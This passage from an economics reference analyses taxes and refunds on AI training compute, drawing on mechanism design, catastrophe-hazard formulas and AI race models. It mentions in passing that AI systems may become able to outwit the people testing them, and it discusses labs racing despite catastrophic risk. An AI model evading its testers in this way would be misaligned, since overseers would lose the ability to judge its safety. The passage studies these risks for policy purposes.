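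A lab's bid decides how much it gets, but the other bids and the supply schedule decide what it pays for each amount. Exaggerating would therefore only make it buy units that cost more than they are worth to it. The payback is

share returned = 1 − harm done / (price × units bought)

If a single firm buys 10 units and the harm from each additional unit rises steadily from 0 to 10, the price is 10 and the firm pays 100. The total harm is 50, so the firm gets half its money back. In Montero's example with steadily rising harm, the refund falls to 10 percent of the payment for three identical firms and 2.6 percent for ten. If the firms collude and bid as one, they still buy the efficient amount, but their refund returns to half.

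Honest reporting also matters when permits are free. Montero shows that an older scheme, in which the government buys back spare permits at a price that depends on the firms' own reports, fails if the permits are free, because every firm then claims to want as many as it can get.

The auction leaves most of the money with the government, so it doesn't protect the labs from losses. Montero suggests returning that money by giving each firm the average of what the others would have paid if that firm hadn't taken part, so its own bid can't affect its refund. But the budget balances only roughly. With three identical firms and linear curves, the refunds can total anywhere from 60 to 150 percent of the money available.

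In the three-lab example, every unit does the same harm, so there is no payback and the auction works like a levy of $5 billion. The budget happens to balance exactly. The example's figures are this reference's own.

| | Large lab | Middle lab | Small lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 22.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Refund | 11.25 | 15 | 18.75 |
| Change compared with no levy | −12.5 | −1.25 | +10 |

Every lab reports honestly and the government returns all the revenue, but the large lab is still much worse off. Its refund doesn't depend on what it reports about itself, so it can't get a larger refund by lying, but for the same reason the refund doesn't match its loss. The regulator could add a fixed payment based on old compute records, but those records don't reflect changes since then.

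### Truth, no losses and a balanced budget

This conflict is general. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) consider a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an object. They prove that if both take part voluntarily and have a reason to be honest, then in general no set of rules can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens unless an outsider subsidizes it.

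To apply this to AI, suppose the public can pay a lab to slow down. The lab's loss from slowing down and the public's benefit could each be anything from $0 to $10 billion, and each side knows only its own number. If the loss is $3 billion and the benefit is $8 billion, a deal creates a gain of $5 billion. The government can keep both sides honest by setting the amount each pays or receives so that it doesn't depend on that side's own claim. It pays the lab $8 billion, the public's benefit, and charges the public $3 billion, the lab's loss. Each side ends up $5 billion better off, and the government is $5 billion short.

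Entry fees can't fill the hole. A lab that would lose the full 10 has nothing to gain from any deal, so even a small fee would leave it worse off, and the regulator can't tell which lab that is. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, give the general condition for n participants:

(n − 1) × expected total gain ≤ the sum of the participants' lowest expected gains

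The left side is the deficit from giving every participant the whole gain, even though the gain exists only once. The right side is the most the government can charge in fees without leaving anyone worse off, given that any participant might be the one who benefits least.

The damage can be moderate. If the benefit and the loss are each equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, the best rule with no subsidy allows a deal only when the benefit exceeds the loss by more than $2.5 billion. This rule still captures 84 percent of the possible gains, according to Ausubel and colleagues.

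Making the levy compulsory does not by itself avoid the problem. The theorem's voluntary participation condition requires that no possible type of participant end up worse off than under the status quo. A promise that no lab will lose imposes the same condition, whether or not labs can refuse to pay. Compulsion helps only if the government is willing to break that promise, as in the table, or to bring in outside money.

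A third way out is to set payments without asking anyone to report their gains or losses. Ausubel and colleagues note that the impossibility disappears when everyone knows that there are gains to be had. If the public's benefit were certain to be above 6 and the lab's loss certain to be below 6, a fixed price of 6 would work. A regulator that knew the most each lab could plausibly lose could also pay that amount, if it had the money. At a levy of 2, the leftover revenue lets it overpay each lab by 1. If the public also gave up its whole gain of 9, the overpayment would be 4 per lab. That may be enough to cover uncertainty about money losses, but it looks far too small for disputes about who would have won the race.

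The regulator could also use what each lab knows about its own prospects as evidence about its rivals' prospects. It could tie each lab's payment to the other labs' reports, so that a lab would expect to lose money by lying. The economist Zvika Neeman shows that schemes that elicit the truth this way at almost no cost assume that a participant's beliefs reveal its preferences. That assumption could fail here, because two labs could have the same view of the race and still value winning it very differently.

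Doubling the number of buyers and sellers in an ordinary market cuts the loss from private information to roughly a quarter, but adding people makes the problem worse when everyone must agree to a single yes-or-no decision. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, prove that under such a rule the chance of the group approving an efficient proposal falls towards zero as the group grows, if each person's valuation is private and independent of the others'. The theorem matters little for three labs, but it would be a serious obstacle to promising every citizen individually that the levy will not hurt them.

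### When labs and regulators disagree about the risk

This section has so far assumed that the labs know something the regulator doesn't, but they may also simply think that AI is less dangerous than the regulator does. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer that sells an AI system to many households. The harm to society grows with the number of users. Nobody knows how large it will be, but the developer expects it to be smaller than the regulator does.

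One possible tax makes the developer pay for harm after it happens. This leads to the best outcome if everyone agrees about the risk. But suppose that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and the developer puts its probability at 0.1 percent while the regulator puts it at 10 percent. The developer then expects to pay $1 billion, when by the regulator's estimate it should expect to pay $100 billion, so it will release systems that the regulator would hold back. The developer also can't pay more than it owns, which weakens the tax further.

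A tax charged in advance, like a compute levy, doesn't rely on the developer's estimate of its future bill, but it still has to make up for any caution the developer lacks. In the example of three identical labs, the ideal levy was 5 because each lab already counted the harm of 1 that each unit it bought did to the lab itself. Labs that saw no danger would buy 3.5 units each at that levy instead of 3, and the regulator would have to charge them 6 to bring them back to 3. But if optimistic labs were charged more than worried ones, every lab would claim to be worried. Guerreiro and colleagues find the same incentive to feign pessimism in their model.

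The error in the rate matters little in this example, where the total falls from 27 to 26.25. The refund is more of a problem, because a lab that would want to exaggerate its concern about risk when the government set the levy would want to understate it when the government set the refund. A lab that sees no danger gets nothing from lower risk, so it needs a bigger refund to feel no worse off. If all three unequal labs saw no danger, a levy of 2 would raise 30, but they would need 33 back.

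Guerreiro and colleagues propose a limit on users instead of a tax per user. The regulator first either allows a full release or requires a test on a limited number of people. It then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. The limit restrains optimistic and moderate developers alike, and they prove that this approach achieves the best outcome by the regulator's own estimates of risk, even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

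The size of the test depends on the ratio of the expected future value of what it could reveal to the expected harm of exposing more people now. In one simple case of the formula, with invented numbers, the chance of learning the truth is the square root of the share of the population in the test. A regulator that put the ratio at 0.4 would then test the system on 4 percent of people, while a developer that put it at 1 would choose 25 percent. A developer's ratio is higher if it is optimistic or ignores harm to others.

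The proof is a weaker case against taxes than it first appears. It compares limits with taxes that charge the same for every user, and the paper acknowledges that a tax that jumped high enough when a developer broke the limit would work just as well. A compute levy of this kind would charge a moderate rate up to some amount of training and a prohibitive rate beyond it until the regulator had seen test results.

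Testing must also be safe for the regulator to learn from it. The paper gives the example of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. A limited release can reveal that an AI model is good at breaking into computers, but it can't safely reveal whether one would cause a catastrophe, and training could be dangerous before any release. When a release can't be reversed, the best policy in the paper's economic model is to allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest, so the regulator still has to estimate the risk.

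### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Disagreement about risk also makes "no worse off" ambiguous. Suppose a lab would lose $500 billion in a catastrophe, and a levy would halve the risk of one but cost the lab $14 billion in payments and lost profit. The lab puts the risk at 0.1 percent, so it values the safety gain at $0.25 billion and needs a refund of $13.75 billion to break even. The public puts the risk at 10 percent, which would make the safety gain worth $25 billion to the lab. By that estimate, the lab would come out ahead even if it got no refund and paid another $10 billion.

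If the government used the public's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, it could claim to have made a lab better off while the lab believed it had lost billions. To win the lab's consent, the government has to use the lab's own estimate. That makes the promise to leave the lab no worse off expensive, because the public has to pay more to a lab that worries less about catastrophe.

Judging by each side's own beliefs has a different drawback, because it can count a deal as a Pareto improvement even when the deal makes nothing safer. Suppose the lab pays a $12 billion levy and offers to replace it with a promise to pay the public $500 billion if a catastrophe happens. The lab expects the promise to cost $0.5 billion and the public expects it to be worth $50 billion, so both prefer it to the levy. But the lab would no longer pay a levy on extra compute, so it would probably train more.

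The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, in which people favour the same option only because their differences about the facts offset their differences about what they want. If the lab and the public came to agree about the risk, at least one of them would stop wanting the deal, unless the probability they agreed on left both exactly indifferent.

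In 2014, Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a stricter test called no-betting Pareto dominance. Everyone must prefer the change given their own beliefs, and there must also be a single probability at which everyone would prefer it. Replacing the levy with the lab's promise fails this test. The promise costs the lab less than the levy only if the chance of catastrophe is below 2.4 percent, and it is worth more to the public than the levy only if the chance is above 2.4 percent. No single probability meets both conditions, so the swap is a bet on whether a catastrophe will happen.

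A levy with a refund slightly above $13.75 billion can pass the test. The lab accepts it at its own risk estimate of 0.1 percent, and gains far more at the public's estimate of 10 percent. The public has to add a little under $2 billion to the $12 billion that the lab paid. At 10 percent, halving the risk is worth that if a catastrophe would cost the public more than about $40 billion, so both sides can gain at the same probability. But the test doesn't require that probability to be correct, and if the lab's estimate is right, the public may have paid for very little safety.

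## Risk that accumulates and is shared

Even if the labs and the public agreed about the chance of a catastrophe, the regulator would still have to work out how much harm one more unit of compute does. In the earlier three-lab examples, every unit did the same harm however many units the labs bought. But when a catastrophe can happen only once, the harm from each extra unit depends on how much danger there already is.

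### Flows, stocks and one-time disasters

The bar's noise stops when the band stops, so the tax on an hour of music only has to cover the sleep lost in that hour.

Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air and stays there for a long time, so the tax on a ton released today has to cover the damage it does in every later year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ton does $2 of damage a year, 1 percent of what remains leaves the air each year, and people discount future damage at 3 percent a year. The tax should then be $2 / (0.01 + 0.03), or $50 a ton.

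A catastrophe from AI would be a single event that nobody could undo. Its hazard is the rate at which it occurs, given that it hasn't occurred yet. Hazards add up over time and across labs. As in Gan's race, the chance of surviving a cumulative hazard of H is e^(−H). In one of Gan's examples, a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year. The chance of a catastrophe in that year is about 11 percent rather than 12, because it can happen only once.

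If a catastrophe would cost L, the expected loss is therefore

L × (1 − e^(−H))

Now suppose a lab adds a small amount of hazard, ΔH. The chance of survival falls by about e^(−H) × ΔH, so

harm of the extra hazard = L × e^(−H) × ΔH

The harm per unit of hazard is the loss, L, multiplied by the chance of surviving everything else. When H is 0.1, the harm is about 0.90L. When H is 1.39, it is only 0.25L, because there is a 75 percent chance that something else would have caused the catastrophe anyway. If L were $100 trillion, a training run that added 0.001 to the hazard would do about $90 billion of harm in the safer world and $25 billion in the more dangerous one.

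A regulator that charged each lab for the harm from its own extra hazard would thus charge less for the same training run if the other labs became more reckless. The same hazard would also do less harm to rival labs. In Gan's high-danger case, a lab's expected stake is 0.24 in the race and 0.79 under the common rule, so a given amount of hazard harms a rival more than three times as much under the common rule as in the race.

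The survival factor is a modest correction compared with the other unknowns. It changes the rate by a factor of four as the chance of catastrophe goes from zero to 75 percent, while the developer and the regulator in an earlier example disagreed about the risk by a factor of 100. But the survival factor can also make the first step towards safety look like a waste of money, and better risk estimates wouldn't remove that effect.

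### Stuck in the dangerous outcome

Suppose each of three labs can develop AI slowly, which adds 0.02 to the cumulative hazard, or fast, which adds 0.46. Going fast earns a lab an extra $2 trillion before any catastrophe can happen. A catastrophe would cost the public $10 trillion, and the labs ignore that cost. These numbers are invented, and $10 trillion is far too low for a catastrophe that killed most people.

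| Labs going fast | Chance of catastrophe | Harm if one more lab goes fast | Labs' extra profit minus the public's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | $3.4 trillion | −$0.6 trillion |
| One | 39% | $2.2 trillion | −$1.9 trillion |
| Two | 61% | $1.4 trillion | −$2.1 trillion |
| Three | 75% | – | −$1.5 trillion |

If all three labs are going fast, one that slowed down would give up $2 trillion and save the public $1.4 trillion. Every lab would pay a tax equal to that $1.4 trillion of harm and keep going fast. If all three are going slowly, one that sped up would do $3.4 trillion of harm, and a tax of that size would stop it. Each outcome is therefore stable under the tax a regulator would calculate from it, although the slow one is better by $0.9 trillion.

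To get from the fast outcome to the slow one, the regulator has to charge more than $2 trillion, which exceeds the harm it can measure at the start. An official who judged the slowdowns one at a time would reject the first, because it lowers the total from −$1.5 trillion to −$2.1 trillion. The second slowdown produces barely any net gain, and almost all of the gain comes from the third.

Economists call this a non-convexity. In the bar example, the total rises to a single peak as the music increases and then falls, so a regulator that keeps making small improvements will reach the best outcome. Here the total has two peaks with a valley between them, so small improvements lead only to the nearer peak.

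In the study of pollution, this problem goes back to Starrett (1972), *Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities*, and to work by William Baumol and David Bradford in the same year. A factory that pollutes a river can do a fishery no further harm once the fishery has closed. The best outcome may therefore be a clean river with a fishery or a dirty river without one, and a half-clean river may be worse than either. A tax can push people towards one of those two outcomes, but it can't stop the ones in between from being worse.

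According to Murty (2010), in *Externalities and fundamental nonconvexities*, a Pigouvian tax may not lead to a Pareto-efficient outcome when there are non-convexities like these. Murty examines a remedy that combines prices with set quantities and unanimous consent. Here, that could mean offering each of the three labs a stated payment if all of them go slowly. The public would gain $6.9 trillion from the slowdown and the labs would give up $6 trillion, so the public could pay them enough to make up for it. The tax couldn't fund these payments, because a tax on going fast raises no revenue when every lab goes slowly.

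The trap has limits, because slowing even one lab would be worthwhile from the start if a catastrophe cost more than about $14.4 trillion. So for a catastrophe that killed most people, the low rate calculated in a dangerous world might still be high enough to slow everyone down.

The timing of the labs' earnings also matters. Suppose the $2 trillion arrived only after the danger had passed, so a catastrophe would wipe it out along with the public's $10 trillion. The expected total would then be $9.4 trillion with no lab going fast, and $7.3 trillion, $5.5 trillion and $4.0 trillion with one, two and three labs going fast. Each lab that slowed down would raise the total. The right tax would still rise as the world became safer, but so would a lab's expected profit from going fast. Gan's labs earn everything at the end, whereas real labs sell their models along the way and also hope for a prize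 at the end.

Competition can have two stable outcomes even without a tax. Racing and pacing are both stable in Fudenberg and Koh's example with intermediate danger, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then finds the rival still racing, gets 0.340 instead of the 0.345 it would get by racing throughout. A levy that was slightly too weak might therefore change nothing, while one that led each firm to expect the other to slow down could have a large effect.

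### Other catastrophes

The survival factor covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as other labs. If threats unrelated to AI had a 10 percent chance of ending civilisation over the same period, the harm of each unit of AI hazard would be 10 percent lower. The right levy on compute therefore depends partly on how well governments deal with these other threats.

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) studies disasters that people survive but that leave them poorer. In one example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society prevents them. If there were only one, society would give up to 33 percent of its consumption, now and later, to prevent it. If the other will also happen, that rises to 40 percent, because the other leaves people poorer and poorer people miss each dollar more. Society would give up to 60 percent to prevent both, which is less than the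 80 percent from adding the two separate amounts.

Suppose preventing each of two threats costs 35 percent of consumption. Either project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but society does best by carrying out only one of them. In welfare terms, the benefits of prevention add up while the costs multiply, because each sacrifice leaves people with less to give up for the next. Dealing with the worst threat first doesn't solve the problem. In Martin and Pindyck's example with three threats, society should prevent the two lesser ones and leave unaddressed the one whose prevention looks most worthwhile.

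When a catastrophe kills everyone, the interaction reverses. Suppose there are two threats, the world has a 50 percent chance of surviving each, and removing either one costs 0.3L. Removing only one isn't worthwhile, because it raises the chance of survival from 25 to 50 percent, which is worth 0.25L. Removing both is worthwhile, because it raises the chance from 25 to 100 percent, which is worth 0.75L and costs 0.6L.

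AI could cause either kind of disaster. A cyberattack that wrecked the banking system would fall under Martin and Pindyck's catastrophes, and a loss of control that killed everyone would fall under the survival formula. Better defences against pandemics would be a reason to raise a levy meant to prevent extinction, but might be a reason to lower one meant to prevent economic ruin. A regulator therefore can't find the right rate by calculating one for each threat separately and adding them up.

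### Having dangerous AI and advancing it

Slowing AI down can add danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as people are exposed to it. A step risk comes with a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI, and doesn't grow while people wait. Delaying AI therefore lets state risks build up for longer, including some that a safe superintelligence might have prevented.

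AI development can involve both kinds of danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts them into one formula:

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the lab's best model. The state hazard, h, is the monthly danger of having a model that capable in the world. The step hazard, k, is the danger of each further unit of capability, since nobody yet knows how a stronger model will behave. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards.

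Without safety knowledge, slowing down doesn't reduce the step hazard, because the lab still climbs the same steps. The total state hazard grows, because each model stays in use for longer. Suppose the state hazard is 0.02 a month and the whole climb adds 0.30 of step hazard (invented numbers). If the climb takes 18 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66. If it takes 36 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02. In this example, going half as fast raises the chance of catastrophe from 48 to 64 percent.

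So a delay reduces risk only if the lab, or somebody else, uses the time to make AI safer. For a short pause, after which the lab carries on as it would have done before, Gan gives the formula

hazard removed per month of pause = m × A − w

Here m is roughly the fraction by which a month of safety research cuts all later hazard, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model. At the start of the takeoff period in the high-danger case, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so each month of pause removes about 0.117 of hazard (mA − w). Multiplying this by the 25 percent chance of survival shows that the first month lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points.

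Pausing for a month is worth less later in the takeoff, because the current model is more dangerous to live with and less danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. In a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed, a pause does more harm than good from month 15.9 onward. That point moves to month 16.7 if the lab shifts its research compute into safety work during the pause, and to month 14.8 if it uses all its compute to serve customers.

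In Gan's model, three quarters of the danger falls in roughly the last three months, so the turning point comes when most of the danger is still ahead. This result depends on the danger ending when the takeoff period does, for example because a very capable AI that is still under control helps make its successors safe. If the danger continued afterwards, moving faster near the end of that period would help much less.

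A pause can work better if it doesn't start immediately. Suppose safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period, but half of what a lab learns at the start no longer applies to the final model. A 12-month pause then works best if it starts at month 9.2. The benefit of waiting is small, though. Starting then cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 27 percent, while an immediate pause would cut it to 30 percent.

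A compute levy taxes training, which advances capabilities, but not inference, which keeps existing models in use. That makes sense if the danger comes from each new advance. If the danger comes mainly from having capable models around, a levy could increase it by making labs spend longer with models that nobody yet knows how to control. Even if both hazards exist, a constant rate would be wrong at some point. In Gan's model, an extra month is beneficial early on but harmful near the end.

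The regulator could avoid setting a price by limiting the hazard directly. The AI Futures Project gives the example of 1 percent a month for each company. Under a limit close to that, Gan's final model would have about 57 times the permitted hazard without any safety knowledge, so research would have to halve its hazard almost six times. If a lab put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. If the research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the total would be 34 months. Gan allows only 30 months for the whole takeoff before a rival might catch up. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, and a regulator needs that number whether it sets a limit or a price.

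### Total compute or the largest run

In Gan's model, every lab adds to the risk, as if its most advanced system were a separate chance for something to go wrong. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on whichever firm has the more capable AI, so a follower adds nothing until it overtakes the leader. A single levy rate for all labs can suit Gan's model but works badly in Fudenberg and Koh's.

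This example uses the same three labs of different sizes. Each puts all its compute into a single training run and ignores the danger to itself. Without a levy, they use 7.5, 6 and 4.5 units. The example assumes that each unit in the largest run does $5 billion of harm and that the smaller runs do none. The table compares this reference's own calculations for the best single rate, a higher rate and a limit on the size of each run, with money in billions of dollars.

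| | Large, middle and small lab's compute | Harm prevented | Profit lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy of 1.67 per unit | 6.7, 5.2, 3.7 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Levy of 4 per unit | 5.5, 4, 2.5 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Limit of 5.5 units per run | 5.5, 5.5, 4.5 | 10 | 4.25 | 5.75 |

The limit gives the best possible outcome. It cuts the large run, trims the middle one just enough to stop it from becoming the largest, and leaves the small one unchanged. A single levy rate would have to be $4 billion a unit to shrink the large run by the same amount. At that rate the other two labs also cut 2 units each without making anyone safer, and the policy costs more than it saves. Even the best single rate achieves little more than a third of the possible gain.

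A levy could match the limit by charging nothing for the first 5.5 units of a run and at least $4 billion for each unit beyond that. No lab would then exceed 5.5 units, so the levy would raise no money to refund. The labs would still be $4.25 billion worse off, before counting any gain from lower risk or a slower race. The more the danger comes from the largest run, the harder it is for a well-targeted levy to fund refunds or safety work.

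A related problem arises in industries that companies can freely enter and leave. Carlton and Loury (1980), in *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities*, point out that a per-unit tax adds the same amount to a company's average cost whatever its size, so the size at which it can produce most cheaply stays the same. In the long run, the tax changes how many companies there are but not how big each one is.

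A tax per unit is enough if the harm depends only on the industry's total output. If the harm also depends on how that output is divided among companies, the government generally needs a second tool, such as a fixed fee or payment for each company. Carlton and Loury prove that the right combination of a tax per unit and a fixed amount always works in their model.

Suppose the harm of a training run equals the square of its size. A run of 10 units does 100 of harm, while ten runs of 1 unit do only 10 in total. Near the end of the large run, each extra unit does about 20 of harm. A levy of 20 on all 10 units would collect 200, twice the harm done. If 10 units were the best size, Carlton and Loury's formula would exempt the first 5 units and reduce the bill to 100. The last unit would still cost the lab 20, so it would have the same reason not to exceed 10 units.

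Their model assumes many small, identical companies that each choose the size that makes production cheapest, whereas AI labs do huge training runs because these produce better models. An exemption for each company would also encourage a lab to split in two, as equal refunds did, and in Gan's model having more labs intensifies the race.

AI risk probably falls between the two versions. The leading lab reaches each new ability first and may take on most of the step hazard, but every lab that keeps a dangerous model in use can add to the state hazard. A levy with a moderate rate for everyone and a steep one for the largest runs would fit that mixture better than a single rate, but the regulator would have to estimate two kinds of harm instead of one.

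### Refunds later, danger now

A lab can spend a refund only if it survives to receive it. Suppose a lab pays a levy of $12 billion today and will get its refund after the takeoff period. If the lab has a 25 percent chance of surviving, the refund has to be $48 billion to be worth $12 billion now, even ignoring interest. If the chance is 94 percent, $12.8 billion is enough. A later payment can't compensate people who have died, so any money meant to make up for the risk has to be paid beforehand.

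Late refunds also change which labs are hard to compensate. A lab that worries about catastrophe needs a smaller refund than other labs if it is paid immediately, but it will heavily discount a refund that arrives after the danger. Labs that see no danger will discount a late refund only for interest. Paying refunds in the same year as the levy, or billing each lab only for its levy minus its refund, as Sweden does, would avoid most of this problem.

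The discount applies to charges as well. If a lab could defer its $12 billion charge until after the takeoff period, and it put the chance of survival at 25 percent, it would weigh the charge as if it were $3 billion. A deferred tax would therefore do the least to restrain the labs that took the danger most seriously.

A levy on new training also comes too late for the models that labs have already built. H counts only the hazard still ahead, so danger the world has already survived no longer matters. But old models can stay in use and keep adding to the state hazard. Suppose they will add 0.7 whatever the labs train next. The chance of surviving them is about 50 percent, so the harm of new training is at most 0.5L per unit of hazard. The standard formula would then give labs a lower rate on new training because their past training was dangerous.

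Carbon dioxide stays in the air whatever its emitter does next, but a lab can switch a model off, at least if nobody else has a copy. A monthly charge on keeping a dangerous model in use would give the lab a reason to switch it off, which a tax on new training would not. A refund based on past compute would pay the most to the labs that had trained the most.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, stopping all new training doesn't end the danger either, because AI that is ahead of safety knowledge remains dangerous until safety catches up. If safety advances half as fast as AI does in a race, each year of racing takes a year of pausing to make up. When safety is too far behind, the leading firm does better by racing on, because by waiting it would give up growth and still face the danger. A levy that began at that stage would therefore need a larger refund.

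## Whether taxing training compute lowers the risk

The labs in Gan's model put 5 percent of their compute into safety research, however much compute costs. A real lab could respond to a tax by cutting its safety work along with its training, and might end up more dangerous than before. It might also build the same systems with less of the taxed compute, or lose ground to foreign labs that don't pay the tax.

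### Labs that choose how safe to be

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that choose both speed and safety. Each lab buys compute at a market price and splits it between making its system more capable and making it safer. The more capable its system is relative to its rivals', the better its chance of winning a prize. In the basic version, a disaster at any lab costs every lab the prize and does further damage to each of them. The model rests on two equations:

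capability = B × (capability compute)^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ (capability)^θ

A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how fast safety and capability grow with compute, and θ (theta) measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. For identical labs, the paper's Claim 1 is that a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if

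θ > α/β

Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies a lab's odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both ½ and θ is 2, the multiplier is 0.71, so growth makes the lab more dangerous and a tax that shrinks it lowers the risk. If θ is ½ instead, the multiplier is 1.19, so growth makes the lab safer and the tax raises the risk.

The paper's abstract, formal claim and algebra all give the same condition, but a sentence in the introduction reverses it. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, looks different only because it describes a fall in price. Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many sets of values and found that the claim held each time, but they did not prove it.

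The table gives this reference's own calculations from their equations, for two identical labs with α and β at ½. In a disaster, each lab loses the prize plus an amount equal to half the prize's value. The constants are set so that the risk always starts at 19 percent.

| θ | Chance of disaster with no levy | If all compute costs twice as much | If only capability compute costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
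| ½ | 19% | 21.0% | 17.2% |
| 1 | 19% | 19.0% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 19% | 17.8% | 16.5% |

Doubling the price of all compute makes the labs buy about half as much, but the risk changes by no more than two percentage points. Even when θ is 2, the labs cut safety compute by 53 percent and capability compute by only 36 percent. The risk falls because a less capable system is easier to make safe, but the labs offset some of that benefit by spending less on safety.

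If the levy exempts safety compute, the risk falls in all three rows. That is a strong reason for an exemption, but an exemption would also give labs another reason to relabel ordinary work as safety research. Some relabelling would be hard to dispute, because researchers often have to train a capable model to study how it might go wrong.

Nobody has measured θ for systems that could cause a catastrophe. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they get bigger, and take it as a hint that cheaper compute might improve safety. But those models were far weaker than the ones a tax would target, and safety may get harder to achieve once a system can outwit the people testing it.

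When labs differ, the price each one pays also matters. If capability makes safety much harder, subsidising the weaker lab brings the two closer together, and both spend less on safety to stay competitive. Subsidising the stronger lab is often better in that case, though if the conflict is severe enough, no subsidy is best. A levy that charged the largest training runs most would also narrow the gap, so it could shrink the most dangerous run and still lead both labs to spend less on safety.

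In the summary, Jensen is lukewarm about using prices alone and suggests that taxes or discounts tied to what labs do, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, would probably work much better.

### Few labs or many

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine what happens when labs have more or less to spend. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work, and each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk when AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value.

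Below that number, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI even after allowing for the chance of doom. Above it, a firm expects to lose but races anyway, because a rival's disaster would hurt it just as much. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, more resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work alongside its capability work.

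A tax that took resources from every firm would therefore always delay AGI. It would also make AGI safer when it arrives if many firms are competing, but more dangerous if only a few are. The number of firms at which the effect reverses depends on the size of the prize and the danger, so counting the frontier labs isn't enough to tell which case applies. Dziuda told the school that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources", and favours limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

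A full refund would cancel the tax's slowing effect on a lab that is short of money. A lab that spends its whole $100 billion budget on compute could pay a 25 percent levy, get the $25 billion back and buy as much compute as before. It would slow down only if the government kept some of the money, or if the levy applied only to capability work, which would make safety work cheaper by comparison.

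### Losses that both rivals share

Labs might also ignore the danger at the moment when it matters most. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two rivals that are both able to deploy AGI. It is worth V if it is safe, which has probability π, and deploying it costs I. If it is unsafe, each rival loses D, whichever of them deployed it. The rival that goes second gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are

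leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A rival deploys as soon as leading pays better than following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out and leaves

deploy when V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)π]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost each rival $10 trillion, AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe, deployment costs $100 billion, and the follower gets nothing. Each rival will deploy once AGI is worth $111 billion. Counting both rivals' losses, deployment is worthwhile only if AGI is worth more than $2.3 trillion. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would raise the $2.3 trillion threshold but leave the $111 billion threshold unchanged.

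A levy that only the leader pays adds to I, so it does not cancel out. A $20 billion levy would raise the threshold from $111 billion to $133 billion. If the value of AGI doubled every year, that would delay deployment by about three months. Raising the threshold to $2.3 trillion would require a $2 trillion levy.

Tan prefers to make the leader post collateral, which it would forfeit if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. In the formula, a penalty that falls only on unsafe systems must equal 2D, or $20 trillion here. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much against global ruin, and sees collateral as more useful for disasters that people would survive. Sharing the prize could achieve the same delay. With these numbers, the rivals would wait until AGI was worth $2.3 trillion if the follower were guaranteed about 48 percent of its value.

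But a levy that both rivals pay whatever happens doesn't affect a lab's choice between going first and letting its rival go first, just as the catastrophe doesn't. By the time a lab can deploy, it has already paid the levy on the experiments and training behind its system, and it can't get that money back by waiting. A fixed refund doesn't affect the choice either, because the lab receives it in both cases. A training levy can delay when a lab is able to deploy, but it affects the final decision only if going first takes more taxed compute than following.

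The cancellation depends on the pessimistic assumption that if one lab waits, its rival will immediately deploy an equally risky system. Labs in Gan's model do give the danger some weight, because a lab that slows down removes its own share of it.

A lab that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an even stronger reason to hurry. Suppose it puts the chance that its system is safe at 95 percent and its rival's at 90 percent. Going first then lowers its expected loss by $500 billion. Deployment costs $100 billion, so a levy of less than $400 billion would not hold it back. Tan cites the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as having justified racing this way.

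### How closely capability follows training compute

Suppose the levy does make labs train less. This reduces the danger only if their systems become less capable, or arrive later.

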